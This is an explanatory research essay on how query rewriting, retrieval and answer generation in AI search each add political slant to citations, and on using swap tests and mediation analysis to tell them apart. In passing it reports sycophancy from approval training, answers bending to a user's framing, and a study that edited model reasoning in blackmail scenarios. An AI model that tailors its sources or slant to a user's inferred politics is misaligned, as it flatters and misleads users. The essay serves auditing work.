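# Separating query rewriting, retrieval and generation as sources of citation slant in AI search

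## How an AI search system gets from a question to its citations

An AI search system answers a question in prose and links to web pages as support. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode all work this way. A traditional search engine gives the user a ranked list of links to read, while an AI search system reads pages for the user and shows fewer links. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 4.3 distinct links per AI answer across 55,936 queries, against 10.3 on the first results page of a traditional engine.

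The links an AI search system cites may depend on who is asking. Suppose a conservative and a progressive ask the same assistant the same political question and get links to different outlets. The answer alone does not show whether the difference came from query rewriting, retrieval or generation.

First, in query rewriting, a language model turns the user's message into one or more search queries. Next, in retrieval, a search engine or other index returns documents for those queries. Finally, the model acts as the reader: it opens some of the documents, writes the answer and chooses which pages to cite. Some systems skip query rewriting. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that sends the user's query straight to the retriever, then pastes the query and the retrieved documents into a prompt for the model. In either design, the model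 may not open every page in the results or cite every page it opens.

### One question, two users

In a hypothetical case, two people ask an AI assistant, "What do voter ID laws do to turnout?" Earlier in their conversations, one mentioned volunteering for the county Republican party and the other mentioned canvassing for progressive candidates. Each remark is a persona cue, meaning anything in the prompt, the conversation or stored memory that indicates who the user is or what they believe. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories when it writes its search queries, so a cue can be months old.

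The model first searches for "voter ID laws effect on turnout study" for both users. It then searches for "voter ID election integrity" for the conservative and "voter ID voter suppression" for the progressive. All three searches are reasonable, but "election integrity" and "voter suppression" are each far more common on one political side, and the pages that match each phrase come disproportionately from that side's outlets. Each user's searches return ten pages, of which the model opens five and cites four.

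A simple measure of this is the lean score, which is the share of right-leaning sources in a set minus the share of left-leaning ones. It runs from −1, when every source leans left, to +1, when every source leans right.

| Pages | Conservative user: right / center / left | Lean score | Progressive user: right / center / left | Lean score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | 4 / 3 / 3 | +0.10 | 2 / 3 / 5 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
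| Opened | 2 / 2 / 1 | +0.20 | 1 / 1 / 3 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cited | 2 / 1 / 1 | +0.25 | 1 / 0 / 3 | −0.50 | 0.75 |

The table has no row for queries because a query has no publisher. A researcher can instead compare the wording of the queries, or run them through a search engine and score the results.

In this example the gap is already 0.40 before the model opens a page, and it nearly doubles by the time the answer appears. We can't tell from these figures how much of the final gap comes from the queries and how much from the model's reading, because the model worked from two different lists and we don't know what it would have cited from the same one. The small numbers are also a problem, because with four citations, replacing one left-leaning outlet with a right-leaning one moves the score by 0.5.

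The pattern would be simpler if the persona cue affected only one stage. If it affected only query rewriting, the reader would choose citations from both lists in the same way, perhaps by citing the top four results each time, and the citations would differ only because the lists did. If it affected only the reader, the two users would have identical queries and results, but their answers might cite different pages from the same list of ten. The conservative's answer might cite a right-leaning policy institute and the progressive's a civil rights group.

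If a difference began in retrieval, identical queries would return different results. There is usually no obvious way for that to happen, because the search engine receives little besides the query. Zhang and colleagues found that only 38 percent of domains appeared in both AI and traditional results, and they think the likely reason is that AI systems search with broken-down queries instead of the full context the user provided. If the queries for a conservative and a progressive are identical, the text gives the engine no basis for treating the two users differently. The engine can pass on or amplify a difference already in the query, as when a two-word change brings back a largely different list, but to create one it needs other information, such as the user's location or account. Traditional engines do personalize results, which is why Zhang and colleagues used private browsing windows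 and switched off ChatGPT's memory. Location is a complication because it correlates with politics. A search from a rural county may bring up local outlets that lean differently from those in a big city, even if the user has revealed nothing about their views.

### Citation slant and outlet ratings

Citation slant is a systematic lean, political or otherwise, in the sources an answer cites. It can be a lean that every user gets or a difference between users who ask the same question. Zhang and colleagues measured the lean that every user gets. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the average source fell left of zero for all six AI systems and for Google and Bing, ranging from −0.53 for Google to −1.25 for Grok. Those figures don't measure differences between users. A system can lean left equally for everyone, or it can look balanced on average because opposite leans for conservatives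 and progressives cancel out. The gap between users is harder to explain, and the stages of query rewriting, retrieval and generation matter most for it.

Measuring either kind requires ratings of the outlets. AllSides, an American company, sorts outlets into Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right, and its *Media Bias* page lists more than 2,400 rated sources. The company combines several methods. In its editorial reviews, a politically balanced panel places an outlet on a scale from −6 to +6, where Center runs from −0.99 to +0.99. In its blind surveys, members of the public rate articles without knowing who published them; 761 people did this in December 2024 for five outlets, including the Associated Press and Breitbart. In a newer method, which AllSides (2026) introduced in February, six reviewers independently judge 15 headlines and 7 full articles.

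Media Bias/Fact Check, or MBFC, rates outlets on a scale from −10 to +10. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, reviewers look at at least 10 headlines and 5 news stories per outlet. The outlet's economic ideology and social values each make up 35 percent of the score, while the balance of its straight news reporting and bias in its editorials each make up 15 percent. An outlet at −5 on both economics and social values would score −3.5, which MBFC labels Left-Center, even if its news pages and editorials were perfectly balanced. The averages that Zhang and colleagues found all fall within MBFC's "Least Biased" band, from −1.9 to +1.9.

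An outlet's rating predicts the slant of a single article less well than the lean score requires. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) scored more than nine million US newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018, using a language model trained to predict the party of a politician who would share a given article. Among journalists who changed employers, the outlet accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in article slant, a breakdown the paper calls descriptive. Journalists who moved also shifted their average slant by 77 percent of the gap between the old outlet and the new one. Outlets therefore have an average lean, but single articles vary widely around it. The outlet may explain more of the variation among the sites an assistant cites, which probably differ from one another more than newspapers do.

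The scatter matters most for outlets near the middle. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied news sharing on Facebook and among more than 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to voter records. They argue that outlet-level scores can make an outlet look centrist when Democrats share some of its stories and Republicans share others. Their data describe audiences, and the stories' content could differ less than their audiences do. Still, an assistant picks individual stories, as partisan sharers do. It could cite a centrist newspaper's report on voter fraud to the conservative and its report on closed polling places to the progressive, and the lean score would be 0 for both.

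AllSides warns that an outlet it rates Center may still run biased articles, and it rates the news and opinion sections of some outlets separately. It also revises its ratings, and in December 2025 it moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left. That change lowers the lean score by 0.5 for an answer with four citations, one of them to The Bulwark. Mastrine of AllSides told Poynter (2021) that a five-point scale is "inherently limited" because an outlet can fall between two ratings. The lean score loses more detail because it has only three categories.

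Some cited pages have no lean rating. MBFC covers news sites, but a question about voter ID might lead to a state election office or a political science journal. Zhang and colleagues dropped domains without an MBFC record. If an answer cites one right-leaning outlet and three unrated pages, its lean score is +0.25 when the unrated pages count in the total and +1 when they do not.

Random errors in outlet ratings mostly shrink the measured gap in lean between two users' citations. A bigger problem arises when an assistant shows the two users differently slanted articles from the same outlet, because the outlet's lean score misses that difference entirely. Citations can therefore be slanted even when the measured gap is zero. Scoring individual articles would catch more of the slant. Ad Fontes Media already builds its outlet ratings from panel scores of individual articles, but someone would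 have to score every page an assistant cites.

### Why the stage matters for the remedy

A trained model both rewrites the query and chooses the citations. Developers train such models partly by having people compare answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer, which can teach it to please people. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI's own account mentioned changes meant to incorporate user feedback better. In its current rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

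The same pressure could also affect which sources a model cites. If conservatives and progressives each prefer answers that cite outlets they trust, training on their preferences rewards a model for guessing which outlets those are. If the training covers the whole search, it also rewards the queries that found those outlets. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number and type of citations strongly influenced users, even when the attributions were wrong. But the effect on sources remains a conjecture, since no published experiment appears to have tested whether approval training changes the queries a model writes or the outlets it cites.

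Some evidence suggests that answers shift toward the user's framing after retrieval. In a study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 21 participants put debate questions such as "Why should zoos exist?" to You.com, Perplexity or Bing Copilot, and 19 of them complained of one-sided answers. One said that the answer seemed to conform to the question even though its cited sources discussed both positives and negatives. In that case the sources were balanced, and the model that wrote the answer introduced the slant into the text, following the wording of the question.

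The approval training that shapes the assistant does not affect the search index, which ranks pages by features such as matching words, links from other sites and signs of quality. A developer who finds a gap in citations between users therefore has to know which stage causes it before choosing a fix. If the gap comes from the queries, the developer can keep the persona cue away from the step that writes them, or have the model always search in both sides' vocabulary. Those changes would help little if the model picks pages the user would agree with from a balanced list, and the developer would have to change how the model chooses its citations. If the search engine adjusts its results to the user's location or account, retraining the model does not help, and the developer has to stop sending that data or ask the search provider to ignore it.

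### Slant and legitimate tailoring

A good assistant should sometimes give different users different sources. Someone in Georgia who asks which ID to bring to the polls needs Georgia's election office, and someone in Oregon needs a different page. A user who asks for the conservative case on voter ID should get conservative sources. It becomes a problem when a user asks a plain question and the system adds a political perspective they didn't ask for. The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* contrasts a lens the user deliberately chooses with "a filter you can't see".

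The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 sets a similar limit. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from a guess about what they want to hear. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, which resembles the invented one above, users who have called themselves committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling unless they have requested a partisan view. An assistant would struggle to meet that standard if its sources came from only one side. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

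A system could arguably have a little more latitude when two outlets report the same turnout figures accurately, because citing the one a user already trusts might make a true claim easier to accept. But the user cannot see that choice or know what the other outlet's story included. A lean score can show that there is a difference, but not whether it is harmless.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI states as a general standard that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant". A model can match the user's tone, but its facts, coverage and reasoning should not change with the user's slant. OpenAI tested this with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, writing five versions of each question that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions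 as the model's own, or covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted prompts were nearly objective. Emotionally charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had a larger effect than conservative ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any sign of political bias.

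None of those numbers covers citations. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation, saying it involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection". That is a fair reason to test search separately, since a single score for the finished answer would mix the stages together. The evaluation also varied the question instead of holding it fixed across different kinds of users. One of its mildly conservative prompts is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, while the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Those questions call for partly different sources whoever asks them. With a persona cue, the question can stay word for word the same, which makes a difference in sources harder to attribute to what the user wanted to know.

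## Swapping one stage at a time to find where slant enters

If the conservative's and the progressive's citations differ more than citations from repeated runs with one user do, the persona cue caused the difference. A swap test narrows down where the cue acted by giving one stage the other persona's input and leaving the other stages unchanged. For example, a researcher saves the ten pages that the model found for the progressive, then has the model write an answer from those pages with the conservative's cue. If it cites the same outlets as it did for the progressive, the cue had no effect on generation, at least with those ten pages.

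### The paths from persona to citations

The three stages give a persona cue three main paths to the citations:

- **Persona → queries → documents → citations**
- **Persona → search engine → documents → citations** (through the user's location or account)
- **Persona → reader → citations**

In many assistants, a single model handles every stage in one conversation. Its search queries, and possibly its private reasoning, stay in the conversation while it writes the answer, so they can also influence the answer. Even after a researcher deletes the user's remark about canvassing, the model may still infer the user's politics from its earlier search for "voter ID voter suppression".

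Reasoning left over from an earlier run can measurably affect a model's answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a hint that favored a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For 40 questions, they picked a run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They then copied that reasoning, a sentence at a time, into a prompt that had no hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A researcher who runs a swap test therefore has to decide whether to move the old queries and reasoning along with the documents, and moving only the documents best isolates their effect.

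### Total, document-carried and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001, illustrates the split with sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, which affect whether they get the job. But a court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently about a man with the same qualifications. In AI search, the mediator of interest is the set of documents, which takes the place of the qualifications, and the reader takes the place of the employer.

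Let Y(d, r) be the average lean score of the citations when the model receives the documents it found for user d and the persona cue of user r. With L for the progressive and R for the conservative, there are three effects to define:

- The **total effect** is Y(R, R) − Y(L, L), the gap between what the two users get in ordinary use.
- The **document-carried effect** is Y(R, L) − Y(L, L). The reader has the progressive's cue both times, and only the documents change. Pearl calls this the natural indirect effect.
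- The **direct effect on the reader** is Y(L, R) − Y(L, L). The documents stay the same, and only the cue changes. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect.

"Natural" here means that the system found the documents for an actual user. A researcher could instead write a list by hand, with five left-leaning and five right-leaning pages, and change only the cue. That would measure a controlled direct effect, which shows how the reader treats a balanced list, but perhaps no user ever gets a list like that.

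No real user gets the combination in Y(L, R), the progressive's documents with the conservative's cue. In research on people, this is a serious obstacle. Pearl points out that measuring a natural direct effect would mean testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, address the problem by assuming that, among people with the same treatment and the same recorded background, the mediator varies as if it were randomly assigned. They stress that even a randomized experiment cannot test this assumption directly. Software removes most of the difficulty, because a researcher can start the same model twice from the same state and give the second run the documents found in the first.

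The persona cue is also easy to divide. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) defines direct and indirect effects by supposing that a treatment has separable components, each with its own contribution to the outcome. A future trial could then give people one component without the other. Such a trial is hard to imagine for many treatments, but in AI search a researcher can put the cue in the prompt that asks for queries and leave it out of the prompt that asks for the answer.

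### The arms of a swap test

The simplest design has four arms, which differ only in where the cue appears.

| Arm | Cue when writing queries | Cue when writing the answer | Difference from the "neither" arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | – |
| Query writer only | yes | no | Effect through queries and documents |
| Reader only | no | yes | Effect on the choice of citations |
| Both | yes | yes | Total effect of the cue |

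The researcher should run these arms separately for each persona, because one cue may have a larger effect than the other. A system that already leans left for everyone might change little when told that the user is progressive, but a lot when told that the user is conservative.

To split the gap between two users, the researcher moves material from one to the other:

1. Run the question with each user's cue and save the queries, the ranked results, the text of the opened pages and the citations.
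2. Replay the saved queries. Sending both users' queries from the same neutral account and location shows how much the wording alone changes the results. Sending one user's queries from two different accounts or locations shows how much the search engine adjusts to the user.
3. Replay the saved documents. Give the model the progressive's documents with the conservative's cue, and the other way round.
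4. Replay each user's documents with that user's own cue. The citations should look like those from the original runs. If they do not, the replay itself is changing the model's behavior.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) also recommend recording which passages entered the model's context and why the search ended. They ran a version of the reader-only arm on factual questions, giving four models the same passages with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Although the passages contained the right answer, a confident wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. It changed the accuracy of the other three models by at most 2 points. A direct effect on the reader can therefore be large in one model and almost absent in another, so a result for one assistant is weak evidence about others.

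Replaying the documents under the opposite cue follows the crossover design described in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013). The experimenter treats a subject, records the mediator, then gives the subject the opposite treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The design relies on two assumptions. The first round must not influence the second, which is hard to guarantee with people but easy with a model that starts a new conversation with its memory off. The subject must also respond the same way whether the mediator's value is assigned or arises by itself. Replaying each user's own documents checks the second assumption for the two combinations that occur in real use, but the crossed combinations have no original run to compare with.

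Imai and colleagues explain why testing each link separately generally fails to show how much the cue changes the citations through the documents. In such a design, one experiment tests whether the cue changes the documents, and another tests whether different documents change the citations. Suppose that on half of all questions the cue shifts the lean of the documents by 0.40, but the reader balances its citations whatever the list contains. On the other half, the cue leaves the documents unchanged, but the reader passes on any lean they have. On average, the cue then shifts the documents by 0.20, and the citations move by half of any shift in the documents. Multiplying the two averages gives a document-carried effect of 0.10, although the true effect is zero for every question. In some cases the separate tests even give the wrong direction for the effect.

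The cue needs the same wording and position in every arm. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) describes earlier work that measured larger biases when the persona appeared in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. It also describes work that found stronger effects from dialect and explicit statements than from names and conversation histories. If the query writer gets the cue in a system prompt and the reader gets it in an old chat message, a difference between the stages may come from the cue's placement.

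A cue stored in memory has no effect unless the system retrieves it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show that removing a memory the system never retrieves leaves the output unchanged, however much that memory would have mattered if retrieved. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with long chat histories, the system failed to retrieve 54 percent of the memories that the questions required. Researchers who store "I volunteer for the county Republican party" in memory and find no citation slant should check that the memory reached the prompt.

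The same reasoning applies to ordinary logs, which contain the conservative's documents only with the conservative's cue and the progressive's documents only with the progressive's cue. If the two lists share few pages, the logs provide almost no evidence of how the reader model would treat one user's pages under the other user's cue. Behnam and Wang address this by reserving a few places in the context for memories drawn at random with known probabilities. A developer could do something similar with search results by adding a few random pages from the other persona's list and counting how often the model cites them.

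### A worked example

In this invented example, each cell gives the average lean score of the citations over many runs.

| | Reader has the progressive's cue (L) | Reader has the conservative's cue (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents found for the progressive (L) | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Documents found for the conservative (R) | −0.10 | +0.10 |

In ordinary use, the progressive gets −0.30 and the conservative gets +0.10, so the total effect is 0.40. The other two cells come from the swaps.

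The score can move from −0.30 to +0.10 in two orders. Changing the documents first raises it by 0.20, to −0.10, and changing the cue then adds another 0.20. Changing the cue first raises it by only 0.10, to −0.20, and changing the documents then adds 0.30. The total change is 0.40 either way, but the documents account for half of it in the first order and three quarters in the second. Robins and colleagues give both versions of the document effect, calling the 0.20 here the pure indirect effect and the 0.30 the total indirect effect. Researchers who report only one should say what they held fixed.

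The routes disagree because the two effects depend on each other. Starting from the progressive's cell, the documents alone add 0.20 and the cue alone adds 0.10. If the effects were independent, changing both would add 0.30, but it adds 0.40. The remaining 0.10 is the interaction:

Y(R, R) − Y(L, R) − Y(R, L) + Y(L, L) = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.30 = 0.10

One likely reason for such an interaction is that the model can cite right-leaning outlets only if the retrieved list contains some. The conservative's cue makes the model more likely to cite these outlets, and their queries retrieve more of them.

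The interaction can be the whole effect. Suppose the progressive's list has no right-leaning outlets, and the reader ignores such outlets unless the user is conservative. Changing only the documents or only the cue would do nothing, yet the two users would get very different citations. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this pattern, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then needs them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone. An interaction can also be negative. If nearly every page in the conservative's list leans right, the cue can add little.

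The Shapley rule, which comes from game theory, gives each stage a single figure by averaging its effect over the possible orders. The documents get the average of 0.20 and 0.30, which is 0.25, and the reader gets the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. This splits the interaction of 0.10 equally between them, which is a convention that no experiment could confirm. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that analysts often treat this kind of interaction as a nuisance, but argue that it can be informative in its own right. It therefore makes sense to report the 0.10 separately as well. The rule also works for three stages, such as the wording of the queries, the engine's use of the account, and the reader, but the researcher then needs eight cells and averages over six orders.

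A developer choosing a fix needs the individual cells more than the averages. If the developer hides the cue from the query writer, both users get the same documents, and the remaining gap is 0.10 if those documents are like the progressive's or 0.20 if they are like the conservative's. Hiding the cue from the reader instead leaves a gap of 0.20 or 0.30, depending on which user's reader the model resembles without a cue. Hiding the cue from the query writer looks like the better fix in this example, but a model without a cue may not behave like either column, and its queries may not resemble either user's. Adding a "no cue" row and column would settle that.

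A hand-made balanced list cannot replace the swapped cells. Subtracting the reader's effect on such a list from the total of 0.40 leaves a remainder that has no meaningful causal interpretation when the reader's and the documents' effects interact, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*.

### Why comparing retrieved and cited pages is not enough

Many studies can record what a system retrieved and what it cited, but cannot swap individual stages. They can still compare the gap in lean between retrieved pages with the gap between cited pages. In the voter ID example at the start, the surfaced pages differed in lean by 0.40 and the cited pages by 0.75. That comparison does not by itself show that the reader's response to the persona added the other 0.35.

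A reader that ignores the persona could produce every number in the earlier table. Suppose it always opens the first five results and cites the first four. Suppose also that the conservative's first four results are two right-leaning pages, one center page and one left-leaning page, while the progressive's are one right-leaning page and three left-leaning ones. The fifth result is a center page in both lists. The persona then has no direct effect on the reader, and the whole gap of 0.75 comes from the documents and the order in which the engine ranked them.

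The subtraction shortcut can also miss a reader that responds to the persona. Suppose a reader would cite the left and the right equally from either list if it had no cue. With a cue, it favors the user's side, and the cited pages end up 0.40 apart. The surfaced pages were also 0.40 apart, so subtraction gives zero for the reader, even though the citations would not have differed without its response to the cue.

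A reader's choices from a list depend on the list's lean, but also on rank, the fame of the outlets, the length of the pages and how well each page answers the question. Two lists differ in all of these at once. When both users' readers work from the same list, these features are the same for both, so the gap in citations is the direct effect for that list. Subtracting surfaced lean from cited lean can describe where a gap widens, but not why.

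### Agents that search more than once

So far the model has found all its documents before reading any, but many assistants search, read, and search again. An early page on voter ID may mention a court case, and the model's next query may name that case. Another page may mention fraud convictions, and the model may search for more about them only for the conservative user. Later queries therefore depend on the documents that earlier queries returned, so the stages form a loop.

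Writing out the rounds in order turns the loop into a long chain. The persona affects the first queries, which bring in the first documents, and the documents and the persona together shape the second queries. The first documents now affect the citations in two ways, because the model may cite them and because they steer its later searches. Pearl shows, in an example with the same structure, that data and a fully specified causal diagram are not enough to estimate the effect along only one selected path. In an experiment, the researcher has to choose how much of the run to freeze.

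Freezing the first round means giving both users the same first queries and results, then letting the model continue freely with each user's cue. The remaining gap includes all later effects of the cue, such as different follow-up queries, opened pages and citations. Freezing the whole run means fixing every query, result and opened page, so that only the final answer can vary. Any remaining gap then comes only from how the model writes the answer and chooses citations from the same material.

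Suppose the worked example involved several rounds of search, with the following gaps between the two cues:

| Held at the progressive's version | Gap in cited lean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| First queries and results | 0.25 |
| All queries, results and opened pages | 0.10 |

Freezing the first round removes 0.15, which is the contribution of different first searches and everything they led to. Freezing the rest removes another 0.15, the contribution of later searching and opening. The remaining 0.10 is the direct effect on the choice of citations, as in the earlier table. These shares also depend on the order of freezing, and they could differ if the run were frozen at the conservative's version.

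Choosing which leads to follow is part of the model's judgment, and in this example it accounts for more of the gap than the final choice of citations does. A researcher who froze only the whole run would find the 0.10 and might conclude that the persona hardly matters to the model's judgment. The partly frozen run is more useful to a developer deciding whether to hide the cue during the search.

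Experiments on factual questions suggest that the difference between the two designs can be large. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) fixed the first page of results in an artificial collection and changed only whether a document supporting the right or the wrong answer came first. When the models could search further and open documents, putting the wrong one first made nine of ten detectably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt supplied all the evidence, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt contained full documents and the search page only short snippets. Still, an experiment that only supplied documents would have missed most of the effect.

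Even freezing a single round requires choosing between fixing the list of results, which lets the model decide which pages to open, and fixing the text it reads. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, and their two agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 percent of runs. Two users can therefore get identical results while their agents read different pages. Pagadala and colleagues also changed the number of results per search from five to 20. They note that an agent may respond with different later queries or stop at a different point, so the comparison measures the overall effect of the setting, not the effect of the extra documents alone.

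### When replay creates an unnatural situation

A swap test can put the model in a position it would not have reached by itself. Given the conservative's cue, it might never have searched for "voter suppression," but the swap places that search in its history. The model might then ignore the material, try to correct for it or search again.

Macar and colleagues compared natural and artificial changes of this kind. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, they inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote by hand, or took from another model or a different run of the same model, mostly had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when they resampled the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning by itself. Replaying saved queries or reasoning might therefore understate how much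 those steps matter. This is probably less of a problem when swapping documents, because they come from outside the model in ordinary use too, and a search engine can always return something unexpected.

The way the researcher delivers the documents also matters. Putting them all in the prompt turns a search task into a reading task. If the search tool instead returns the saved pages whatever the model asks for, the results may not match the query. A third option is to write a false history in which the model appears to have made the searches itself. Xiao and Yu used such histories, but had to leave out one model, Claude Fable 5, because its safety layer filtered them. They also gave the models a neutral history of similar length to test whether a false history has an effect regardless of its content. Qwen3-Next always switched to a more productive search strategy with no history, but did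 so 87 percent of the time with the neutral one. The other eight models they tested this way showed no such drop. A neutral history is also a useful control in swap tests because it shows how much of a change comes from the replay itself.

The same passages can also lead to different behavior when the model can still search. In one part of their study, Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passages without letting it search, and it answered correctly 89 percent of the time. In another part, it had the same passages from the start but could also search. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit and gave no answer. A swap test on citations could have the same problem. If one cue makes the model more likely to keep searching, the runs that end with citations are no longer a fair sample, so the researcher should report how many runs in each arm produced no citations.

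A researcher can avoid an artificial history by running the conservative's version many times and keeping only the runs in which the model, on its own, writes the same queries it wrote for the progressive. This works when the two personas often lead to the same queries. If they almost never do, too few runs will match, and the researcher has to rely on replay.

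## How much citations vary when nothing about the user changes

Running the same question with the same persona many times also shows how much an assistant's citations change on their own. A gap between personas has to exceed this noise floor.

Most studies of repeated runs measure Jaccard overlap, the number of sources two answers share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. If two answers cite four outlets each and share two, they cite six distinct outlets in total, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The measure falls quickly as answers diverge, and is only 0.6 when they share three of their four outlets.

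### Repeated runs of the same question

Three studies from 2026 put the same questions to the large consumer assistants repeatedly. They come from research on how visible companies and websites are in AI answers, so their questions were mostly about products and general facts.

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. Two answers to the same question had a median overlap in cited domains of about 0.30 on Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 on SearchGPT and 0.50 on Perplexity. Gemini gave around 40 citations per answer and SearchGPT six or seven, but within each system the overlap hardly depended on the number of citations.

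Because the web could have changed over nine days, Sielinski also repeated the running gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours. The sites cited most often still changed order. Checksums of the daily pages showed that the text of most of the cited pages stayed the same from one day to the next. Edits to the pages are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the search engine could still have ranked the same pages differently.

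Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions about laptops, running shoes, phone plans and real estate to four systems on about 45 days, then repeated each question up to ten times within 24 hours. Average citation overlap was 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, depending on the topic, and 0.32 to 0.43 within 24 hours, so asking on different days added little or no variation.

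*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) is the largest of the three studies. In July 2026, it collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 200 questions that call for a list, such as the main crops grown in the United States. Each system received each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, without a login. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32 percent of the time. Each set of 50 runs usually took only a few minutes, and answers further apart in time were no less similar.

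| System | Sielinski (median) | Schulte and colleagues (mean, within 24 hours) | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The most stable system differs between studies. Gemini had the lowest overlap in one and the highest in another. The studies used different questions, languages and months, and the 0.85 for Perplexity covers every source it displayed, because it does not mark which ones it cited. Overlap also varies widely by question. Schulte and colleagues found some questions with overlap above 0.8 and others below 0.2. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, saw a similar spread when they asked a literature-review tool the same ten questions twice, four days apart. For one question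 21 of the 22 references reappeared, and for another only 13 of 38 did. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise floor on the questions and system under test instead of using a figure from these studies.

None of the three studies scored the political lean of the sources, and overlap is a poor guide to it. If an assistant replaces one left-leaning newspaper with another, the overlap falls but the lean score stays the same. The noise floor for lean could therefore be much lower than these overlaps suggest. It could also be high, because in an answer with four citations, replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one changes the score a lot.

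### Causes of the variation

A language model writes by sampling, which means it repeatedly picks the next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. With a fixed seed, the model still samples, but the computer draws the same random numbers each time.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website received as each of two models answered 80 questions 20 times. None of the search queries they could observe matched the user's wording exactly. The pages that surfaced in two runs of the same question had an average overlap of about 0.30, or 0.40 when they counted websites. More than 40 percent of the pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs.

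Search engines constantly add pages to their indexes and reorder results. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a research agent, reports that the same query returned noticeably different results even within a short interval.

Search engines can tailor results to location. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching the location between Germany and the United States changed the answers only slightly on average, but for about one question in six, the change was substantial on at least one system. Researchers can fix the location their requests come from, but they usually can't control which of the provider's servers handles them.

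The provider can change the model without telling the user. In two of the sessions that Jiang and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model, after 14 successful runs in one and 16 in the other.

In many assistants, the model controls whether a search runs. In the repeated runs by Schulte and colleagues, 57.8 percent of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, which they attribute to its tendency not to search for definitions. They excluded these answers from their overlap figures. An audit of personas should also report the number of answers without citations for each persona, because a persona cue might change whether the model searches.

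| Cause | Does temperature zero or a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|
| Sampling in the model | Mostly |
| Freshly written queries | Mostly in the first round; later queries depend on what the search returned |
| Index and ranking | No |
| Server location | No |
| Model updates | No |
| Runs without a search | It makes the decision more repeatable, but the model may then never search |

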